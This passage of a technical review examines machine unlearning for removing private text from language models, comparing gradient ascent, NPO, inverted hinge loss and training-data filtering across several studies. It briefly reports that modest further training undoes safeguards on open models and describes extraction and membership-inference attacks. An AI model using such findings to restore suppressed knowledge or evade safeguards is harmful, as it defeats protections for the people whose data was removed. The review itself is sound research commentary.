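| OPT 125M | 8.6 | 52.9 | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 67.6 | 92.2 | 49.8 | 11.5 |
| – after unlearning | 1.9 | 30.4 | 49.7 | 8.5 |
| – private decoding | 0.0 | 21.4 | – | 7.1 |
| OPT 1.3B | 23.3 | 67.1 | 50.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 70.4 | 93.4 | 52.3 | 11.5 |
| – after unlearning | 1.6 | 31.0 | 51.9 | 11.1 |
| – private decoding | 0.0 | 24.2 | – | 6.9 |
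| OPT 2.7B | 25.6 | 69.2 | 52.7 | 12.9 |

In the 2.7B model, about eleven updates reduced EL from 70.4% to 1.6% and lowered each of the two performance measures by only 0.4 points. The abstract's claim of "little to no degradation" for larger models holds at this size. In the 1.3B model, the benchmark average barely changed, but dialogue F1 fell by a quarter. The 125M model largely lost the ability to hold a conversation, and its average dialogue score was 0.0 in one of five runs.

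Much of the damage came late in the process. Jang and colleagues also recorded the models earlier, when their scores on the target passages had just dropped below OPT's. By then the 125M model's EL was already down to 3.7%, but its dialogue F1 was still 8.0. The model lost most of that remaining score as unlearning lowered its MA from 50.1% to the threshold.

Unlearning also gives no control over what replaces the removed text. In one of the paper's examples, the 1.3B model could reproduce a blogger's biography before unlearning, but afterwards it broke off partway through and continued with an invented passage about "the British singer" and his recent singles. Another continuation repeated a single sentence over and over. A false biography might be no improvement for a person who wanted their details removed.

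### Comparing it with private decoding and OPT

Private decoding mixes the model's output at each step with a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, and samples from the mixture. The weights stay the same. Jang and colleagues increased the uniform share until the target passages met the forgetting threshold. EL fell to zero, but the mixing affects every answer the model gives, and at 2.7B dialogue F1 dropped from 11.5 to 6.9. Unlearning did far better at that size but much worse at 125M, where it scored 2.6 against private decoding's 7.3.

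The study uses OPT to represent models trained on data with duplicates removed, because the models from the main earlier study of that approach were not public. OPT was less likely than GPT-Neo to recite the target passages, and the group concludes that removing duplicates helps. But OPT is a poor control for this, because its developers used only part of the Pile and added other text. They did not explicitly train it on the Pile's GitHub portion, one of the sources of the target passages, so OPT may have failed to recite some passages because it had never seen them.

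### Larger groups and different kinds of text

Unlearning 128 passages at once seriously damaged models of every size. The 2.7B model's benchmark average fell from 52.3% to 44.4%, with individual runs ranging from 34.8% to 50.2%. When Jang and colleagues split the same passages into four groups of 32 and unlearned one group after another, performance showed almost no loss. The model also didn't relearn the groups it had already forgotten, which matters to a company that receives removal requests over months or years.

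The later groups also took only one or two passes, far fewer than the first. The researchers suggest that the passages resemble one another, so that unlearning some weakens the model's memory of the rest. If so, the update also affects text outside the group being removed, which helps when that text is due to be removed next but not when someone wants to keep it.

Results also depended on the kind of text. In a separate experiment, the group trained the 1.3B model to unlearn eight passages from a single source in exactly ten passes, again with five samples per source. Unlearning emails from the energy company Enron lowered benchmark accuracy by only 0.4 points, while unlearning patent backgrounds lowered it by 4.5. Court opinions were the hardest to remove, with an average EL of 12.1% after the ten passes, more than double the threshold.

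Jang and colleagues see a pattern in which unlearning structured text, such as code or lists of addresses, harms the model less than unlearning ordinary prose. That would help with privacy, since contact details are an obvious target for deletion requests. But results varied a lot within some sources. The five patent samples ended between 38.8% and 48.4%, so which eight passages were in a sample mattered about as much as their source. The Enron runs were much more consistent, at 49.0% to 49.7%.

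### What can still pass the threshold

A passage can meet both conditions and still be partly extractable. For a 200-token passage with n = 10, EL averages over 190 openings. Suppose the 2.7B model fails at every opening shorter than 180 tokens but recites the rest exactly when given 180 or more. It would then succeed on ten of the 190 openings, or 5.3%, which is under the threshold of 5.53%. MA could also be well within its limit. Anyone who had the first 180 tokens could still extract the last 20, which is enough for an address or an account number.

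EL also ignores any match shorter than ten tokens, so a phone number surrounded by different words may not count. The researchers tried minimum match lengths (n) from 5 to 40 on the 1.3B model and found that average benchmark accuracy stayed between 49.85% and 49.93%. This shows that a stricter standard would barely have affected accuracy, but it is little evidence of how safe the standard is. For groups of passages, they compared only the group's average with the threshold, so individual passages may have remained above it.

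The comparison text is another weak point, which Jang and colleagues acknowledge. The threshold comes from a broad mixture of unseen Pile text, but the fair comparison for a passage is how well the model would predict it if it had been left out of the training data. The model would predict a common software licence well, because it would have learned the wording from other copies. It might predict an unusual private letter much worse than average. Unlearning can also overshoot. In one 2.7B run with a single passage, MA ended at 3.0%, compared with an average of 34% for unseen text. A score that low could suggest that somebody had asked for the passage to be removed.

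The attacks were also simple, because the testers always prompted the model with the passage's opening words and took the most probable continuation. The researchers note that real attackers may use more complicated methods, and later evaluations tried several. They also cite work on image models in which removing some people's data made other people's data easier to expose. They leave open whether this happens in language models.

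### Whether unlearning improves a model

Jang and colleagues report that unlearning sometimes improved models. On Lambada, a test of predicting a word from a long stretch of context, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 125M-parameter model, from 57.4% to 67.5% for the 1.3B model and from 62.2% to 70.1% for the 2.7B model. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) wrote in the abstract of the paper's December version that unlearning "sometimes even substantially improves" the model. They dropped this claim from the 2023 abstract but kept the figures in the introduction.

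Each figure is the best of 25 runs. With 32 passages at 125M, the five runs ended with Lambada accuracies of 2.6%, 17.1%, 42.3%, 44.5% and 45.6%, an average of 30.4%, below the starting point. The researchers tested groups of 1, 4, 8, 32 and 128 passages on each of the three models, and average Lambada accuracy rose in only two of the fifteen combinations. With 32 passages, it rose from 57.4% to 62.1% for the 1.3B model and from 62.2% to 64.5% for the 2.7B model. With every other group size, average accuracy fell for both models.

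Perplexity on other text rose at every model size. On Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it went from 16.2 to 21.1 at 2.7B, from 18.6 to 26.8 at 1.3B and from 38 to 1,986 at 125M. Jang and colleagues left perplexity out of their main results, arguing that gradient ascent spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary without much changing which token is most likely. This is plausible for the 2.7B model, whose other scores held up, but not for the 125M model. A more even spread also matters in any product that samples tokens instead of always taking the most likely one.

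The lab followed up the apparent gains in a second 2023 paper, *Gradient Ascent Post-training Enhances Language Model Generalization*. Yoon, Jang and colleagues applied up to 15 steps of gradient ascent to OPT models of three sizes, with 300 runs per size and one random 200-token passage per run. They tested the models on the same four dialogue tasks and eight of the nine earlier benchmarks. They left out Lambada, so the follow-up does not settle whether the original gains were real.

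Median dialogue F1 rose from 11.8 to 12.3 at 350M, from 13.0 to 13.6 at 1.3B and from 13.5 to 14.1 at 2.7B. Median accuracy on the eight benchmarks barely changed, going from 50.6% to 50.9% at 1.3B and from 51.8% to 51.7% at 2.7B. Even these medians are biased upward, because Yoon and colleagues kept the step with the best validation score in each run and reported that same score. The best of up to 15 noisy measurements tends to look like an improvement even when nothing has changed.

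The researchers tested the best dialogue models on separate data, and the gains held. F1 at 2.7B rose from 13.8 to 14.7, slightly above the 14.5 of an OPT model more than twice the size. Human judges also preferred the 2.7B model's replies to the original's, for example by 43% to 17% on coherence, with the rest tied. The replies were longer and less repetitive, which fits the idea that gradient ascent flattens the probabilities, making a small model less likely to repeat stock phrases. This is decent evidence that a carefully chosen run can improve dialogue, but choosing it takes labelled examples of the task. The abstract also claims that the method makes models comparable to ones two to three times larger "across 12 different NLP tasks", which goes well beyond the benchmark results.

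The gains also seem to have little to do with forgetting. Unlearning computer code, which OPT's developers had not explicitly included in its training, gave the highest median dialogue score at all three model sizes. In the two larger models, unlearning the passages that OPT was most likely to have memorised gave the lowest score.

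## Later tests of unlearning, and facts kept outside the weights

The 2023 study counted a passage as forgotten once the model could neither continue it nor predict its tokens any better than it could for text it had never seen. Both conditions concern wording, so a model could meet them for a sentence about a woman's illness and still answer correctly when asked what illness she has. Two benchmarks from 2024 tested for this remaining knowledge by questioning models after unlearning.

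### Questions about removed text

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and the smaller Phi-1.5 on the full set, then tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. No real text mentions these people, so a model trained only on the remaining authors could serve as the reference for complete forgetting. For each question about a removed author, the researchers computed a ratio comparing the probability of a correct answer with the probabilities of several wrong ones. They then tested whether these ratios had the same distribution in the unlearned model and the reference. A p-value below 0.05 means the test detected a difference between the two models.

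Gradient ascent did little visible harm to Llama-2 when used to remove two authors, but the p-value never rose above 0.01. With larger groups of authors, any model that came close to passing the test had lost most of its general usefulness. The three other methods in the study had the same problem. TOFU has since become the de facto testbed for unlearning, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025).

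*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used real text and scored recitation and knowledge separately. In one test, Llama-2 7B had to forget roughly 0.8 million tokens of BBC news articles while retaining other articles. The scores measure overlap with the correct text or answer, from 0 to 100. NPO, explained further on, is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent.

| Model | Reciting removed articles | Answering questions on removed articles | Answering questions on kept articles |
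| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the removed articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on kept articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO, plus training on kept articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

Gradient ascent alone left the model unable to answer questions about either the removed articles or the kept ones. Training on the kept articles at the same time brought the score on removed articles close to the retrained model's, but halved the score on kept ones. The model in the NPO row recited the removed articles far less than a model that had never seen them, yet it answered questions about them almost as well as before. Scores based on wording, like those in the 2023 study, therefore cannot establish that a model has lost the facts.

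The collapse is consistent with the good 2023 result for the 2.7B model, which had to forget only 32 passages, or 6,400 tokens. In the news test, models had to forget 125 times as much text. Lee and colleagues checked each model after every pass through the articles and stopped once its score on kept articles fell below the retrained model's 55.0. Gradient ascent must therefore have lowered that score from at least 55.0 to zero within a single pass.

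Splitting a large request into batches, which worked in 2023 for groups of 32 passages, did not help at this scale. Lee and colleagues removed four batches of 0.8 million tokens one after another, and the models' usefulness tended to fall with each batch.

### People whose data is rare

Most tests of unlearning choose the text to remove at random and report an average. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, argue that this understates the risk to people with unusual records. Models tend to memorise outliers more strongly, and a random sample rarely includes them. In the Enron email collection, for instance, Houston's area code 713 appears 135,307 times and Allentown's 484 appears once. (By "minority" they mean any value that is rare in the data, whether or not it marks a social group.)

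They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails containing phone numbers and Llama-2 7B on 50,000, then unlearned 1% of each set. They compared unlearning a random sample, the same sample with every area code changed to 484 before training, and real emails with the rarest area codes. The altered emails differ from the originals only in the area code, so any extra leakage must come from the new code's rarity.

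To measure leakage they used membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a text was in the training data. Its success is an AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random removed email above a random unseen one, with 0.5 for pure guessing. The leakage score is

PL = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

A score of zero means that the attack works no better or worse than on a model retrained without the emails. A positive score means that traces remain. A negative score means that unlearning overshot and made the emails abnormally improbable, which also gives them away. These are the scores for the simplest attack, which uses only the model's loss:

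| Model | Random emails | Same emails, rare area code | Real emails with rare area codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, before unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| GPT-2, gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Llama-2 7B, before unlearning | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Llama-2 7B, gradient ascent | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |

After gradient ascent on GPT-2, leakage was 57% higher for the altered emails than for the random ones, and 42% higher for the real rare ones. Under two other attacks, the excess was 60% and 73% for the altered emails, but only 13% and 7% for the real rare ones. Gradient ascent cut leakage by about half for the random and altered emails and by 63% for the real rare ones, so it was no less effective on the rare data. People with rare area codes were still more exposed afterwards because the model had memorised their emails more strongly to begin with.

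On Llama-2, gradient ascent overshot badly for every group. If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, a score of −0.562 corresponds to an AUC of 0.22, and an attacker who reversed every guess would reach 0.78. The overshoot was largest for the random emails under this attack and one of the others. Wei and colleagues report at least 20% more leakage for minorities in most combinations of method, model and attack, but gradient ascent on the larger model was an exception.

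They also found the method unstable. In their GPT-2 tests, as few as two passes could ruin the model's predictions, and results depended heavily on how much text they removed. Langevin unlearning, which adds random noise to the training updates, gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness. But it needs that noise in the original training too, so a company cannot apply it to a model already trained without it. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result among the three groups instead of the result for the random sample alone.

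### Changing the objective

The damage follows from how gradient ascent changes a model's outputs. A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, show that gradient ascent lowers the target token's raw score at a rate proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 0.999 when p = 0.001. The score is therefore pushed down harder as the model forgets the text, and the weights keep changing until somebody stops the process.

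Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed an objective whose push fades as the text becomes less probable. The NPO loss, which training tries to lower, is

L = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old is the probability that the original model gave a text, p_new is its current probability, and β sets how soon the gradient weakens. With β at 0.1, the gradient starts as strong as in gradient ascent. It falls to 18% of that strength once the text is ten billion times less probable, which for a 20-token answer means each token is about a third as likely as before. Another ten-billion-fold drop reduces it to 2%. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the weights move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under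 NPO.

They tested both on TOFU with the chat version of Llama-2-7B. In the smallest task, forgetting under gradient ascent was best at the sixth update and then got drastically worse. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO combined with training on the remaining authors was the only method that passed the 0.05 threshold and kept most of the model's usefulness. After tuning the balance between NPO and that training, they passed the threshold even when the model had to forget 90% of the authors.

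NPO's advantage over gradient ascent only partly carried over to real text. On the news articles in MUSE, NPO alone reduced every score to zero, just as gradient ascent did, and NPO combined with training on kept articles left most of the targeted knowledge in place. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), which compared the two methods on TOFU with Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly. NPO's milder effect on the model seems to come partly from removing less.

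Two of the 2023 study's authors, Sungmin Cha and Moontae Lee, worked on the alternative that Cha and colleagues proposed, the inverted hinge loss. For each token it is

L = 1 + p(correct token) − p(most likely other token)

The loss lies between 0 and 2. If the model gives the memorised token a probability of 0.9 and the most likely other token 0.05, the loss is 1.85. When the memorised token has fallen to 0.05 and the most likely other token has 0.6, the loss is 0.45. The downward push on the memorised token shrinks to zero as its probability does, and most of the probability goes to one plausible replacement instead of spreading over the vocabulary.

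Cha and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with the same GPT-Neo models, 32 passages at a time, and the same threshold for forgetting. They paired the new loss with ordinary training on Wikipedia text, so the fair comparison is with gradient ascent paired with the same training:

| Method | Dialogue F1: 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | Perplexity on the Pile: 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
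| Before unlearning | 9.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 17.8 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.6 | 8.5 | 11.1 | 577.8 | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, plus Wikipedia | 5.9 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 54.2 | 10.8 | 17.9 |
| Inverted hinge loss, plus Wikipedia | 10.3 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 18.1 | 11.0 | 10.7 |

The new loss prevented almost all the damage to fluency in the smallest model. In the 1.3B model it had no advantage over adding Wikipedia text to gradient ascent, and benchmark accuracy was about the same with either loss at every size. A version that saves compute by training only small added matrices lost 2.7 points of accuracy in the 2.7B model. This experiment again scored only wording. On TOFU, which tests models with questions, the new loss preserved the models' usefulness much better than gradient ascent when they had to forget 5% or 10% of the authors, although the version with added matrices sometimes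 overshot the unlearning target.

### Suppression and deletion

Several newer methods leave the original weights unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts small trainable layers after some of the feed-forward layers and trains only those. *BLADE* (2026) does its unlearning in added low-rank matrices, and lists as a practical benefit that switching them off restores the original model. This makes it convenient for a developer to reverse a mistake, but it also means that after someone asks for deletion, the company still holds the memorised text in the original weights and can remove the matrices that suppress it.

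Suppressed knowledge can also return. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that a modest amount of further training consistently undoes existing safeguards on open models.

Whether the law would accept suppression as deletion is a separate question. South Korea's order to Alipay was based on missing consent, so it does not settle whether unlearning would satisfy a deletion request. Maini and colleagues think that hiding information through prompt instructions gives no real privacy under the right to be forgotten, but their view has no regulatory authority.

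### Keeping text out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering the training data prevents a model from learning, and therefore revealing, biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the full text and some with filtered text. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The stricter version dropped all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put some of them back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

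The filtered models lacked the targeted knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best methods applied to a finished model. Their main comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of unwanted text. They did not test gradient ascent, but nothing in the MUSE and TOFU results suggests it would do better.

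The filtering result does not address the 2023 study's objection that much private text is private only in context. Writing about dangerous biology uses distinctive terms, and O'Brien and colleagues built their keyword list from 24,453 documents on the subject. They could also accept removing a lot of harmless text by mistake. An equally cautious filter for private information would have to remove most writing about ordinary people, because text about something like a neighbour's divorce contains no special terms.

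Filtering training data is more useful for privacy once somebody has asked for their information to be removed, because the developer then has a name or a document to search for. Filtering keeps the text out of the next model but cannot change the current one, so unlearning is a stopgap until the next training run.

### Facts supplied at the time of use

The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone put it in the prompt. This is a weakness when the subject is dangerous, but it also suggests that a developer could keep ordinary facts in documents or a database and give the model the relevant ones with each question. The developer could then correct or delete a fact by editing the record. This only works if the model follows the document when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, and if the model can tell which of several statements is current. The lab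 has studied both problems.

In *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), Hyunji Lee and colleagues at the lab modified standard instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and answers. They placed a relevant document before each answer and computed the loss only on the answer, so that the model learned to use the document without learning to reproduce it. They trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same 29,000 examples with each method, then tested them on eleven question sets with documents supplied.

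The average score rose from 52.9 to 59.2 for Llama 2, from 57.7 to 61.5 for Llama 3.1 and from 60.2 to 66.5 for Qwen. The gains were larger on NQ Conflict, a set designed to expose failures to use the document, where Llama 2's score rose from 54.1 to 75.1. Scores fell on some other sets, and Llama 2 lost almost ten points on one of them. Average performance on eight general tests stayed the same.

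Without documents, the models trained this way did about as well as the standard ones or worse. When the researchers also computed the loss on the document, the models answered better from memory but used documents less well. Hyunji Lee and colleagues conclude that a model trained with documents needs its parametric knowledge less and gradually forgets it. The results would fit equally well if the model still had the facts but had become less likely to use them, because a wrong answer does not show, here or in unlearning, that the fact has gone from the weights.

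The lab published a revised version at EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. In the abstract, available in the ACL Anthology, the lab recommends training one model with documents and another without them, then sending each question to the more suitable model. This worked better overall than training a single model on a mixture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, tested how models handle supplied facts that keep changing. Their benchmark, OAKS, gives a model a long text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and asks the same questions after every chunk. The correct answer to each question changes 4.7 times on average. One part has about 1,200 questions on artificial stories of 128,000 tokens. The other has 870 multiple-choice questions on 39 novels, which paid readers checked chunk by chunk. A model's score is the share of its answers that were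 correct for the text it had been given so far.

The 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 39.4% on the artificial stories and 57.5% on the novels, where guessing would give about 18%. On the questions whose answers changed most often, they averaged 33.3% and 53.0%. The best scores were 66.3% on the stories, from Gemini 3 Pro, and 76.7% on the novels, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models changed their answers when nothing relevant had happened, while others kept giving an old answer and missed whole stretches of the story. Letting a model reason before answering helped a great deal, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the stories from 42.9% to 60.3%.

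Retrieval, in which a search program picks out the 30 most relevant chunks, made little difference on average. It helped some small models but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the stories from 66.3% to 51.3%. A search for a character's location finds every place the character has been, and the model still has to work out which came last.

OAKS is harder than a well-kept database in this respect, because outdated statements stay in the text instead of being overwritten. The results therefore support replacing outdated entries, and suggest that systems that only add to a growing log, such as a chatbot's record of past conversations, may have the same problem.

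Deleting a fact is harder than correcting it because deletion leaves no new record for the model to follow, so it answers from its weights. If the fact was also in the training text, the old answer may come back.
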